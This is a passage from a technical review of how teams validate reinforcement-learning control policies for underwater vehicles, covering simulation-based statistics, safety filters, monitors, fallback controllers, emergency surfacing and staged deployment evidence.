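μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − β·Gᵢ) + (1/k) Σ β·G′ⱼ

Here Fᵢ is the result of real trial i, Gᵢ is the result of its simulated copy, and G′ⱼ are the results of the extra simulated trials. The number β sets how strongly the simulator influences the estimate. If the simulator is always 15 points too optimistic, the error appears in both G and G′ and cancels out.

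Suppose a vehicle docks in eight of ten real attempts. In the simulated copies it docks in seven, failing in both of the attempts that failed in the water and in one more. In 1,000 other simulated attempts it docks 80% of the time. The ten chosen attempts were therefore harder than average, and the estimate should rise. The best β for these figures is about 0.66, which gives

0.80 + 0.66 × (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.87

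The gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated results across the paired trials. With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

Var(μ̂) = (Var(F)/n) · (1 − ρ² · k/(k + n))

With many extra simulated trials, the last factor approaches 1 − ρ², so ten real trials provide as much information as 10/(1 − ρ²) real trials would alone. That is about 28 trials if ρ is 0.8 and about 11 if ρ is 0.3. When ρ is 0.8, ten extra simulated trials make the ten real ones equivalent to about 15, and 100 make them equivalent to about 24, which is most of the possible gain.

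This method is weaker for underwater work because a team has to estimate ρ, the correlation between simulated and real results, from the same few real trials. A correlation of 0.8 measured on ten pairs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.95, so adding simulation could make the ten trials as informative as 11 real trials or as 100.

The method also fails for the rarest and most serious outcomes. If none of the ten real trials ends in a collision, F is zero every time, so the simulated results have nothing to correlate with. Control variates can make estimates of average clearance or docking rate more precise, but they do not reduce the 299 trials needed to show that collisions are rare.

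### Results on other robots

None of the studies that tested these methods used an underwater vehicle, and the correlations they found between simulated and real results range from almost perfect to none. Luo and colleagues paired 138 real drives through intersections with copies in a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes, then added 781 more simulated drives. For the distance to the nearest vehicle, the correlation was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 83%. Without simulation, the same precision would have taken 807 real drives.

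In another test, which measured how well a four-legged robot followed speed commands, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulated runs reduced the variance by less than 1%. Training a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed raised the correlation to 0.62. But the training used 50 of the 200 pairs, and the variance was still only about 6% lower than with real trials alone.

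Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested robot arms that pick up objects. With 60 paired trials and a correlation of 0.72, their method reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 25%. The variance formula predicts a saving of nearly half. The difference probably comes from their more cautious statistics, which fix β at 1 and use intervals that are valid even with few trials. In a set of easier tasks, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

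The control-variate method needs caution when there are few paired trials, because it estimates its own variance from those pairs and the estimate can be too low. In tests, its confidence intervals contained the true value less often as the number of simulated runs grew. For an AUV team with ten tank trials, an interval that is too narrow is worse than a wide one because it overstates how certain the result is.

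Their method of raising the correlation would also work in a tank. A real run and a simulated run can end differently by chance alone, so they simulated each real trial 20 times from slightly different starting positions and averaged the results.

Exact pairing is realistic in a tank with motion-capture cameras, but not in a harbour where nobody knows the current at the vehicle. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for it. The method trains a network on plentiful data from simulators, earlier policies or other sites to predict a trial's result from its starting conditions, then uses the real trials to correct the network's errors. To estimate how often a robot arm would succeed at stacking blocks, it used 5,000 simulated attempts, 100 real ones and 200 photographs of real starting positions. The largest reduction in variance, 38.4%, was in driving tests that used the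 results of earlier policies.

The correction is valid only if the real trials and starting positions come from the conditions in which the robot will work, so tank trials cannot correct an estimate for the open sea. Both of these methods from Luo's group estimate averages, and both papers leave rare, severe outcomes to future work.

### Judging a new policy from an old controller's missions

Many AUVs already have a controller that works. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses recordings of such a controller to judge the safety of a new policy before it steers the vehicle. In this method, the simulator is used to train the new policy but provides no evidence about its safety.

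Each recorded moment has a penalty, for example 1 whenever the vehicle is within half a metre of the pile. The method gives more weight to recordings in which the old controller did what the new policy would do. If the new policy would choose a recorded command with probability 0.3 and the old controller chose it with probability 0.2, the weight is 1.5. The method multiplies the weights for successive commands, and the weighted average of the penalties estimates the new policy's penalty. The team approves the policy once an upper limit on that average is below the permitted penalty.

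A poor simulator then makes approval slower but does not weaken the guarantee. However, some of the guarantee's conditions are hard to meet with an AUV. A PID controller always gives the same command in the same situation, so its recordings contain no alternative commands, and a team would have to add small random variations. The product of the weights can also become very large. A 30-second docking at five commands a second has 150 weights, and if each is 1.05, their product is about 1,500, so a single recording could decide the result. Tangri and Calliess therefore keep the new policy close to the old controller and assume a known upper limit on the product.

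"Safe" here means that the average cost is low enough, which still permits an occasional severe accident. The tests also used only simulated benchmarks, with one simulator standing in for the real world.

Tangri and Calliess's treatment of repeated testing is useful whatever the method. A team that can retrain in three minutes may test 20 policies in a week. If all 20 are unsafe and each test has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe policy, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. They instead divide a single 5% error allowance among all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of it, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%.

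### Measuring the simulator's error

Researchers can measure how wrong a simulator is and then test the controller against errors of that size. Akella and colleagues put a real robot in a random state, give it a command and record how far its next position is from the simulator's prediction. They repeat this N times and take the largest error. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, the error in a new comparison does not exceed this value with a probability of at least 1 − ε. For example, 299 comparisons give 95% confidence for ε = 0.01. They then add random disturbances up to that size to the simulator and test the controller there. On small wheeled robots and a four-legged one, controllers that passed also worked on the hardware without tuning.

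The guarantee covers a single step. If each step has a 99% chance of staying within the limit, and the steps are independent, a 30-second run at ten steps a second has only a 5% chance of staying within it throughout. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 17,500 comparisons, or half an hour of driving at ten a second. Successive moments of one drive are not independent, so a real test would need longer. The comparisons must also cover the conditions of use, because still-water data will not reveal an error that appears only in strong currents.

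Aljalbout and colleagues describe the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, a measure for choosing between policies. A team scores several policies in both the simulator and the real world and calculates the correlation between the two sets of scores. A coefficient near 1 means the policy that does better in simulation usually does better in reality, while one near 0 means a better simulator score doesn't predict a better real-world score, even if all the policies work well.

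| Source | Data needed | What it provides | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sim2Val* | Paired trials and extra simulated ones | A more precise average | All trials come from the conditions of use |
| Badithela and colleagues | The same | An interval valid for few trials | The same, and a score with known limits |
| *X4Val* | Real trials and unpaired data from elsewhere | A more precise average | Real trials and starting positions come from the conditions of use |
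| Tangri and Calliess | Recordings of a safe controller | An upper limit on a new policy's average cost | The new policy stays close to the old controller |
| Akella and colleagues | One-step comparisons on the robot | A limit on the simulator's error | Independent comparisons that cover the conditions of use |
| Sangeerth and colleagues | A simple model and a detailed simulator | A limit on the difference between them | The detailed simulator is close to reality |

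### Searching for failures

Simulation is more reliable for finding failures than for estimating how rare they are. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks: falsification, which looks for any case in which the system breaks a safety requirement; most-likely-failure analysis, which looks for the most probable such case; and failure probability estimation, which estimates how often failures will happen. Only failure probability estimation needs a simulator that gets frequencies right.

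Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures. If one run in 100,000 ends in a collision, 10,000 random runs have about a 10% chance of including one. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (2024) describes random testing in which a simulated underwater vehicle follows a pipeline while, at random, thrusters fail and the water turns murky.

A guided search uses each result to choose the next test. Sitorus and colleagues trained a policy to cause collisions by steering two ships near a simulated vessel that has its own collision-avoidance system. The policy chooses up to five waypoints for each ship. Its reward is higher for courses that intercept the vessel and lower for abrupt turns, so the ships behave plausibly. The vessel collided in 68 of the 100 traffic situations used in training. This is not an estimate of how often ships with this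 system collide, because the other two ships were trying to hit the vessel.

For the vehicle beside the pile, a search could control the current, the moment the DVL loses its lock on the seabed, and a thruster fault. The reward would be higher the closer the vehicle came to the pile, and lower for unlikely combinations. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) applies a related idea to four-legged robots, gradually changing the test scenarios until the navigation fails.

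A failure found in simulation is useful even if the simulator is imperfect, because engineers can check it. They can replay the commands, see what the policy did, and recreate the situation in a tank with a foam or virtual pile. If the real vehicle fails too, they have found a danger without an accident at sea. If it doesn't, they have found an error in the simulator. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence, because the search may have been poor or the simulator may leave out the source of the danger, such as eddies behind the pile.

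False alarms can do harm, however, because retraining a policy to avoid a collision that could happen only in the simulator may make it overly cautious in the water or worse at something else.

Replaying simulated failures in a second simulator can be a quick way to sort them. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) searches for failures of automated cars in a fast, crude simulator, then uses them to guide the search in a detailed one. This took far fewer steps of the detailed simulator than searching there from the start. An AUV team could search in MarineGym and replay the failures in Stonefish. A collision in both deserves a tank test first, while a collision in only one points to the physics on which they disagree.

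### Validating a simulator for a stated use

A team can only show that a simulator is accurate enough to answer a particular question, such as whether a policy keeps a vehicle at least half a metre from a pile in currents up to 0.3 m/s with a payload of up to 1 kg.

The team then needs to decide, before it sees the results, what to compare and how much error to accept. Here it should compare the smallest distance to the pile, because a simulator can reproduce the average tracking error well and still fail to reproduce the lurches. The real trials should include the strongest current and the heaviest payload, and the team should not have used any of these trials to calibrate the simulator.

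For safety, errors in the dangerous direction matter most. Suppose that in ten paired trials the real vehicle came up to 12 cm closer to the pile than its simulated copy. If the simulator predicts a smallest distance of 0.60 metres, the team should plan for 0.48 metres, which breaks the limit. Ten trials are only weak evidence for this correction. Under the formula Akella and colleagues use, the team can be 95% confident that the 12 cm covers at least 74% of future runs. Covering at least 95% of runs with the same confidence would take 59 trials.

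Validation of a simulator against field trials can be narrow. *Testing and Evaluation of Underwater Vehicle Using Hardware-In-The-Loop Simulation with HoloOcean* describes tests in which a torpedo-shaped AUV called CougUV received simulated sensor readings on its own computer and moved its real fins in response, while the simulator calculated the resulting motion. This setup tests the software and its timing as well as the control method. The team then compared simulated depth and heading control with trials in a reservoir and a lake in Utah. Heading settings tuned in the simulator transferred fairly well.

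The simulation had no currents or waves, and there was little disturbance in the real trials. The comparison therefore supports using the simulator to tune depth and heading control for that vehicle in calm water. It does not show whether the vehicle can hold position in a current. The team plans to study currents and waves next.

### A simulation-only study: *Learning to Dock*

Some studies are done entirely in simulation. In *Learning to Dock*, Chang, Vivekanadan and colleagues (2025) studied how to train a docking policy that can handle different payloads. They extended a simulator built by Cai and colleagues, which calculates drag as if the vehicle were a box and assumes that thrusters respond instantly. They then trained a simulated BlueROV2 Heavy to enter an open cube 70 cm wide from up to two metres in front.

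They compared four policies, each trained with three random seeds:

- a basic policy that never met a payload in training,
- one that trained with payloads of up to 2.5 kg, mounted up to 10 cm from the centre,
- one that trained with payloads of up to 5 kg, up to 30 cm from the centre, and
- one with the same 5 kg range that also received its three most recent observations.

Each policy then made 20 attempts with no payload, with 3.5 kg and with 7 kg.

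All four policies came about equally close to the dock with no payload and with 3.5 kg. With 7 kg, the policy trained on the wider range without memory came closest, while the policy trained on that range with recent observations did no better than the basic policy. The policy trained on the narrow range had the worst orientation at every payload, and memory improved orientation only slightly. Chang and colleagues conclude that, given good estimates of position and speed, a policy doesn't need randomisation or memory to adapt to unexpected payloads. They recommend starting real tests with the basic policy.

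The study is useful as a comparison of training methods inside one simulator, because the payload is known exactly and is the only thing that changes, which is hard to arrange in a tank. It gives other teams a reason not to assume that more randomisation is better.

The evidence about real vehicles is much weaker. The study trained and tested its policies under the same drag model, with the same perfect thrusters and position readings, so it measured robustness to a payload but not to errors in the simulator. The drag model is a reason for doubt, since the policy that Roche and colleagues trained with a box-shaped drag model failed their real payload test. The 7 kg payload is also at least five times the BlueROV2's limit, so the basic policy's success with it may reflect the simulator more than the vehicle.

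Chang and colleagues' study isn't evidence of safety, because they measured distance from the dock and error in angle, not collisions with the dock's frame. They could have counted collisions in the same runs. They could also have run far more than 20 attempts per condition, since they trained on 2,048 vehicles at once.

They had planned to include real trials but ran out of time. They intend to add more realistic disturbances, a comparison with conventional controllers and tests in water. A modest first test would be to run ten real dockings with no payload and ten with a 1 kg payload, pair each with a simulated copy, and count every contact. Twenty dockings would be too few to show that the policy is safe, but enough to show whether the simulator's predictions about payloads are badly wrong.

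## What protects the vehicle when the learned policy is wrong?

Engineers cannot afford enough trials to show that a policy never fails at sea, so they build layers of protection around it. The table lists these layers in the order they act.

| Layer | When it acts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on force and speed | At every command | Limits that leave enough thrust to brake and to resist the current |
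| Safety filter | When a command would break a stated limit, such as a minimum distance | A position estimate and a model of how the vehicle moves |
| Monitor | When conditions no longer resemble those the policy was prepared for | Good examples of normal conditions |
| Conventional controller | After the monitor raises an alarm | Working sensors and thrusters |
| Abort and surfacing | After a serious fault, such as a leak | Open water above the vehicle |
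| Recovery | Once the vehicle is at the surface | A position signal, a ship and a manageable sea |

### Limits on force and speed

The simplest protection is a cap on what the policy can command. Collision energy rises with the square of speed, so a 40 kg vehicle hits a pile with 20 joules at 1 m/s but 0.8 joules at 0.2 m/s. A cap needs no sensors or model of the water, so little can make it fail.

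Limiting a vehicle's speed or force can still cause harm. A vehicle limited to 0.2 m/s through the water cannot hold its position in a 0.3 m/s current, and drifts into whatever is downstream. A cap on force, like the one in the Girona AUV's docking trials, also limits how hard the vehicle can brake.

### How a safety filter works

A safety filter checks each command before it reaches the thrusters and changes those that would break a limit. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive while the vehicle is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter allows a command only if

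dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The left side is the margin's rate of change. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and grows with it, so the condition lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large but only slowly when it is small.

Suppose a vehicle has to stay at least one metre from a wall. Then h is the distance to the wall minus one metre. If engineers choose α(h) = 0.5h, with h in metres and speed in metres per second, the filter allows these approach speeds:

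| Distance to the wall | Margin h | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 m | 1 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.25 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |

A vehicle that always approaches at the highest permitted speed gets closer and closer to the limit without crossing it. If it starts three metres away, its margin is 74 cm after two seconds and 1.3 cm after ten. A factor below 0.5 makes the vehicle slow down earlier.

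The standard safety filter replaces the policy's command with the closest permitted one, and leaves the command unchanged if it is already permitted. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) takes this filter as its starting point. If the vehicle is 1.5 metres from a wall and the policy commands 0.8 m/s towards it and 0.3 m/s along it, the filter reduces the first speed to 0.25 m/s and leaves the second unchanged.

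Engineers can also put a barrier function in the reward. In *Certificated Actor-Critic* (2025), a simulated AUV learned to cross a crowded 10-by-10-metre pool with a reward based on its distance from the obstacles and a threshold of one metre. This encourages the policy to keep its distance, but nothing checks its commands after training. A filter acts on every command, including those in situations that training didn't cover.

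### When the filter's model is wrong

The guarantee holds only if the vehicle moves as the filter's model predicts. Suppose a current missing from the model pushes the vehicle towards the wall at 0.3 m/s while the policy keeps commanding an approach. The filter allows an approach speed of 0.5h, but the real speed is 0.5h + 0.3. At the one-metre limit, the filter commands a stop, but the current keeps pushing the vehicle towards the wall. The vehicle stops only when the filter commands a retreat at 0.3 m/s, at h = −0.6, which is 0.6 metres past the limit and 0.4 metres from the wall.

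Engineers who know that the current never exceeds 0.3 m/s can subtract that from the permitted speed. The vehicle then stays within the limit in the worst current, but in still water it can't get closer than 1.6 metres, which may be too far for the inspection. Measuring speed over the seabed with a DVL avoids this compromise while the DVL works.

Weak braking causes a similar problem. A 40 kg vehicle that can brake with 20 newtons stops from 1 m/s in one metre, ignoring drag. If a cap cuts the force to 5 newtons, it needs four metres. The filter in the example allows 1 m/s at three metres from the wall, so the vehicle would hit the wall even while braking as hard as the cap allows. The cap and the filter are each reasonable, but engineers have to design them together.

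Cinun and Hu address this with a filter, built for a walking robot, that predicts whether the robot could brake to a standstill while staying clear of obstacles. It checks 120 directions at 20 future moments and combines the resulting 2,400 conditions into one to keep the calculation fast. The robot learned with the filter switched on, and it succeeded in 73.3% and 76.7% of its attempts on two real courses.

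Predictive safety filters allow a command only if a model of the system predicts a safe way to continue after it. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that small deviations from the model can make such a filter fail. They add a second calculation that always has a solution and steers the system back towards safe states. They tested it on numerical examples.

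*Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023) placed a predictive filter around a learned ship controller. Even in simulation, the filter did not prevent a collision in three of 300 runs, which is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3%. In one simulated environment, the filter's extra margins also held the ship back although a feasible route existed.

The filter also needs an estimate of where the obstacles are. Han, Vahs and Tumova (2025), in *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions*, represent an obstacle by many possible positions and base the margin on the worst of them. In simulated AUV tasks, their filter tolerated errors in this estimate up to a bound set in advance. A team that has only simulated its sonar has little basis for choosing that bound.

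### Safety filters in real water

Tests of safety filters on real underwater vehicles are rare. *EROAS* (2024), which describes an obstacle-avoidance system for AUVs, reports that barrier-function and predictive methods work in simulation but have limited use on real vehicles because they need heavy computation and accurate models.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, did test a filter in a tank, on a BlueROV2 with a 3D sonar. The filter estimates how many obstacle points are inside the forbidden zone around the vehicle. If the expected number is Λ, and the points are independent, the probability that the zone is empty is

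P(empty) = e^(−Λ)

To keep the risk below 5%, Λ, the expected number of obstacle points in the zone, has to stay below 0.051. The software represents the surroundings with thousands of particles, each standing for a possible obstacle position and speed. If 8,000 particles represent 20 obstacle points, each particle counts as 0.0025 of a point, so the filter allows at most 20 particles in the zone.

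Because the particles have speeds, the filter can react to an obstacle that is still far away but approaching. In simulations where an L-shaped obstacle moved straight at the vehicle, the vehicle collided in 64 of 100 runs with an older filter that ignored the obstacle's speed, and in none or one with the new filter, depending on the permitted risk.

The team recreated the head-on encounter in the tank. The new filter reacted in time, while the vehicle became unsafe with the older filter. An operator then deliberately drove the BlueROV2 at about 0.2 m/s towards wooden laths and another moving vehicle, and the filter changed the commands to keep a safe distance.

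This is encouraging, but the trial is a long way from an AUV at sea:

- The commands came from a person, so the trial did not test how the filter interacts with a learned policy that corrects its course many times a second.
- Motion-capture cameras supplied the vehicle's position, and the filter ran on a laptop at the other end of a cable.
- The sonar covered 40 degrees from side to side, so an obstacle approaching from the side could appear inside the forbidden zone without warning. Han and colleagues acknowledge that no command can fully compensate for this.
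- The safety limit was soft. To guarantee that the software always found a command in time, the filter could break the limit at a high penalty.

Han and colleagues do not say how many runs they made. The calculation took less than 5 milliseconds on average, so computing time may be a smaller obstacle than *EROAS* suggests, at least on a computer as powerful as their laptop.

Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, added a barrier-function filter to boats controlled by neural networks trained in simulation, because the current could push the boats into each other. Up to eight boats searched for simulated swimmers on a river without colliding. The filter keeps the boats 13 metres apart and assumes that every other boat will turn towards the one it protects at full speed. A wide margin like this makes up for a crude model, but a vehicle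 inspecting a weld from one metre away has no room for it.

In sea trials, *Least Restrictive Halfplane Control Barrier Functions for an Autonomous Hydrofoil Boat* (2026) found that its safety filter was more cautious on the real boat than in simulation. This difference happened to favor safety, but it shows that safety filters can also have a sim-to-real gap.

A simple rule can also override the normal controller. *An Autonomous Sea Turtle Robot that Follows Marine Animals* (2026) describes a swimming robot that estimates distances with two cameras. When an object comes too close, the robot banks away and swims with its strongest stroke until the way is clear. In a pool, 95.4% of 162 such manoeuvres succeeded. That means seven or eight failures in 20 minutes, which a soft robot in a pool can survive more easily than an AUV beside a steel platform.

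A team could test a filter around a learned policy at little risk by using virtual obstacles. The Marseille harbour trials in *Digital Twin Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* tested a policy this way, but without a filter.

### Monitors that detect unfamiliar conditions

A filter checks commands against a limit, while a monitor checks whether the vehicle is still in conditions where its controller can be trusted. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, built a monitor for an uncrewed underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and looks for cracks. Its sonar works from 10 to 50 metres away. The task came from Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA.

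A neural network trained by reinforcement learning steered the vehicle. The team had proved that the vehicle would stay within the sonar's range if two assumptions held. Its position and heading had to be ones the proof covered, and it had to respond to commands as the model predicted. One monitor used the sensor readings to estimate the probability that the first assumption held. Another compared the last four readings with the model to assess the second. Multiplying the two results gives a confidence that the proof still applies.

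The team ran a detailed simulator 194 times. In each run, the vehicle headed towards the pipe and had to turn sharply before coming within 10 metres of it. In about a third of the runs, a fin could stick and limit the turn. When the assumptions did not hold, the vehicle stayed within range only 6% of the time, so the assumptions were worth monitoring.

| Monitor | Chance of ranking a safe moment above an unsafe one |
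|---|---|
| Response to commands only | 66% |
| Position and heading only | 80% |
| Product of the two | 82% |
| Combination learned from joint data on both | 92% |

A monitor that guessed at random would score 50%. The product was sometimes overconfident, by about 18 percentage points in the worst range of its output. Tuning it to be more cautious removed this overconfidence but made its estimates less accurate overall. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety. The "real" vehicle in this study was also simulated.

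Ruchkin and colleagues note that their method could include monitors based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that measures how unusual a new reading is compared with a set of normal ones. For a vehicle, it could work like this:

1. Record 999 moments of normal operation in the water.
2. Give each a score, such as the difference between the speed that a model predicted and the speed that the DVL measured.
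3. Score each new reading in the same way and count how many of the normal scores are at least as high.
4. Calculate p = (that number + 1)/(999 + 1), and raise an alarm if p is below a chosen level, such as 0.01.

If the new difference is 8 cm/s and only four of the normal differences are that large, p is 0.005 and the alarm sounds. If conditions have not changed, the chance of a false alarm on any one reading is at most 1%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

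At ten readings a second, however, a 1% false-alarm rate means about six false alarms a minute. Engineers have to choose a stricter level or wait for several unusual readings in a row, which delays the response to a real danger. The 999 normal readings must also come from the real vehicle, because if they come from a simulator, the sim-to-real gap itself may set off the alarm when nothing is wrong.

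How unusual a reading is does not reliably show how dangerous it is. A DVL whose error grows slowly over hours may never produce a reading strange enough to notice, but the error can still drive the vehicle into the seabed.

### Handing over to a conventional controller

When the alarm sounds, a conventional controller such as PID usually takes over, because engineers know its behaviour and can test it separately. Ruchkin and colleagues also mention a recovery manoeuvre or a request for human help, but an AUV cannot send that request when it is out of acoustic range.

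Switching from the learned policy to a PID controller carries risk because the controller's integral term, which cancels the current, starts at zero and takes time to build up. In those seconds, a vehicle that was holding station beside a pile may drift into it. Engineers can avoid this by starting the integral term at the average thrust the policy was using.

The fallback is also exposed to many of the same faults. If the policy failed because its position estimate was wrong, a PID controller that uses the same estimate will go wrong too. A conventional controller is also not always better in an emergency. In the trials of the robot U-CAT with failed actuators, the learned controller brought it to the surface more often than the baseline did. A fallback needs tests under the faults that would trigger it, with the vehicle's payload on board.

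### The Last Response Engine

The Last Response Engine combines several of these layers. It was developed for an AUV of the UK's National Oceanography Centre, intended for maintenance work such as checking corrosion protection. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes it as sitting between the operator, who gives instructions, and the autopilot, which drives the thrusters.

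According to *ACCESS* (2024), the autopilot takes advice only from the engine, and the operator can be a person or a navigation program. A learned policy could take the same place. The engine keeps a register of obstacles that the sensors have found, and works in four modes:

| Mode | What the engine does |
|---|---|
| Operator Control | Passes the operator's commands to the autopilot |
| Main Operating | Controls the vehicle at up to its maximum speed |
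| High Caution | Slows the vehicle to 0.1 m/s near an obstacle |
| Collision Avoidance | Steers away when a collision may be unavoidable |

The vehicle can switch from Operator Control to Main Operating only if its speed is at most 0.1 m/s, it is more than 7.5 metres from any moving obstacle and more than 0.3 metres from any fixed one, and it is outside the exclusion zones. If a learned policy replaced the operator, the engine would need to be in one of the other modes, because Operator Control passes commands straight through.

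Software with several modes can deadlock, meaning it gets stuck in a state from which it has no next step. If a safety component deadlocks, the vehicle could keep its last speed while an obstacle approaches. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* that the engine's model cannot deadlock. They used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, because their other tool could not handle the real numbers in the model, such as distances.

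The proof that the engine is free of deadlock does not show that it is safe, because an engine that ordered full speed ahead at every step would also be free of deadlock. The proof does not show that 0.3 metres is far enough from a wall, that 0.1 m/s is slow enough in a current, or that the evasive manoeuvre works. Yan and colleagues checked the engine only for deadlock in this study.

The proof is about a model, so it also doesn't show that the software on the vehicle behaves like the model. *ACCESS* lists this among the claims that still need support. The engine also relies on the autopilot to carry out its commands and on the sensors to detect obstacles. *ACCESS* adds a check every 50 milliseconds that obstacle readings are within a plausible range, for example no more than 50 metres away horizontally. A reading of 20 metres for an obstacle two metres away would still pass. In 2024, the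 check ran on simulated data because the vehicle was not yet ready for operational trials.

### Dropping a weight and surfacing

If the other layers fail or the vehicle breaks down, the mission has to end. Sprague, Özkahraman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees*, describe software that continually checks for emergencies before considering the next step of the mission. It aborts the mission if the vehicle leaks, has a stuck propeller or actuator, or gets too deep or too close to the seabed. In open ocean, the vehicle then drops a weight and floats up. The abort is irreversible, so the vehicle continues to the surface even if falling pressure stops a leak on the way up.

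These abort triggers detect broken hardware and dangerous depths, but a learned policy can swing the vehicle back and forth beside a pile without setting off any of them. A team that deploys a learned policy should therefore also connect the policy's monitor to the abort.

Dropping a weight can bring the vehicle to the surface without thrusters, navigation or the learned policy. If an electromagnet holds the weight, a power failure releases it. A neutrally buoyant vehicle that drops 2 kg of lead gains an upward force of about 18 newtons. If its drag is 75 newtons at 1 m/s and increases with the square of speed, it ascends at about 0.5 m/s. The ascent takes a little over three minutes from 100 metres and 1.7 hours from 3,000 metres. During the longer ascent, a current of 0.3 m/s would carry the vehicle 1.8 km sideways.

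Surfacing under ice traps the vehicle, as may have happened to Autosub2, so an electromagnet that releases the weight when the power fails makes things worse. Sprague and colleagues note that missions under ice need more complex responses. The obvious one is to turn back towards open water, but that requires power, working thrusters and a good position estimate, any of which a fault may have disabled. The earlier layers of protection therefore matter more under ice, because releasing the weight may be useless.

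Surfacing in an emergency is also risky near structures. A vehicle that floats up beneath a platform can lodge against a brace, and one that surfaces in a harbour can come up under a ship. The Last Response Engine treats the area just below the surface as an exclusion zone because it was designed for work in an enclosed pond, where a splash could endanger workers and equipment. For a vehicle working there, stopping or moving to a chosen safe spot may be a better emergency response than surfacing.

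### Recovery

At the surface, the vehicle can get a satellite fix, send its position by radio and wait for a ship. Sprague and colleagues note that recovery is often very difficult and costly because AUVs work in remote places. Bad weather can keep a ship away for days, and launching a boat to fetch the vehicle puts the crew at risk. A vehicle drifting at 0.3 m/s travels 26 km in a day, so it needs enough reserve battery power to keep sending its position until someone arrives.

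## What has to be shown before a vehicle is deployed?

Protective layers limit the harm when a policy goes wrong, but somebody still has to decide whether the vehicle is ready to deploy. Teams usually prepare for that decision in steps, starting with tests where a failure does no damage. Suppose a team has trained a policy in simulation to steer a 40 kg AUV into a docking station in a harbour. The steps below combine ordinary engineering practice with requirements from official codes.

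| Step | Evidence | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazard analysis | A list of ways to harm people, property or the vehicle, each with a safeguard | A serious hazard has no safeguard |
| 2. Operating envelope | Written limits on current, visibility, payload and distance from people | The crew cannot check a limit on the day |
| 3. Simulator validation | Simulated copies of real runs that the team did not use for calibration | The simulator is too optimistic by more than a margin set in advance |
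| 4. Software tests | Matching outputs on the training computer and the vehicle's computer, then simulated runs across the envelope | A difference or a collision has no explanation |
| 5. Hardware-in-the-loop tests | The real electronics steering a simulated vehicle, with faults added | A fault leaves the vehicle pushing towards the station |
| 6. Tank | Repeated dockings, with an independent measurement of position | A contact is harder than the station can take |
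| 7. Sheltered water | Dockings in measured currents, with a line or an escort boat | Results are worse than the simulator's margin allows |
| 8. Supervised missions | Whole missions with a crew ready to abort | The crew has to step in for a reason missing from the hazard analysis |
| 9. Release | Mission logs and repeated tests | The payload, software or site changes, or the logs show a drift |

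The team should write the stopping rules before it sees any results. Otherwise, if a deployment is already scheduled, the team will be tempted to dismiss a recent collision as a fluke.

Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) fit learned components into this ordinary sequence in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They suggest judging a learned component by measures such as its robustness to new conditions and its ability to fail gracefully, and a complete vehicle by the outcome of a set mission. In the harbour example, the bench tests mainly assess the policy and its software, and the trials in water assess the vehicle.

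### Hazards and the operating envelope

A hazard analysis starts with the harm and works back to its causes. The docking vehicle could ram the station, hit a diver, jam underneath the station or drift out of the harbour. The causes can be as ordinary as squid or kelp obstructing the fins, which has sometimes happened to the AUV *Explorer* (ISO, *Autonomous underwater vehicles*, 2026). The same standard puts the probability that a component works correctly at 97.9%. If a manoeuvre needs four such components and they fail independently, all four work only 92% of the time.

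Lloyd's Register's *LR Code for Unmanned Marine Systems* (2017) bases its checks on how much a system's failure would matter. Lloyd's Register is a classification society, which checks ships and other marine equipment against technical rules. The Code gives a system a high integrity level if its failure would be unacceptable, a medium level if failure would be acceptable with safeguards, and a low level if it would be acceptable without them. The level determines how thoroughly an independent party has to check the system. The same docking policy could need a low level at an empty test site and a high level beside a diving school.

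For electronics, engineers can calculate how many dangerous faults their safeguards would catch. In *ACCESS*, which includes a case study of the AUV with the Last Response Engine, the engineers did this for the power supply of the proximity sensor:

M = 1 − (rate of dangerous faults that nothing catches) / (rate of all faults in safety-related parts)

The safety-related parts together have 129 faults per billion hours, of which 8.5 are not caught. M, the share of faults that are caught, is therefore 93%, above the target of 90%. Of the 129 faults, 100 are in the memory of a small processor, where error correction catches 99% of them. Without error correction, M would fall to 17%.

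Calculations based on failures per hour do not work for a learned policy, which has no such rate. If a policy responds wrongly to a certain current, it will probably do so every time. The team therefore has to list the conditions that could make the policy fail in the hazard analysis, and either test the policy under those conditions or exclude them from the operating envelope.

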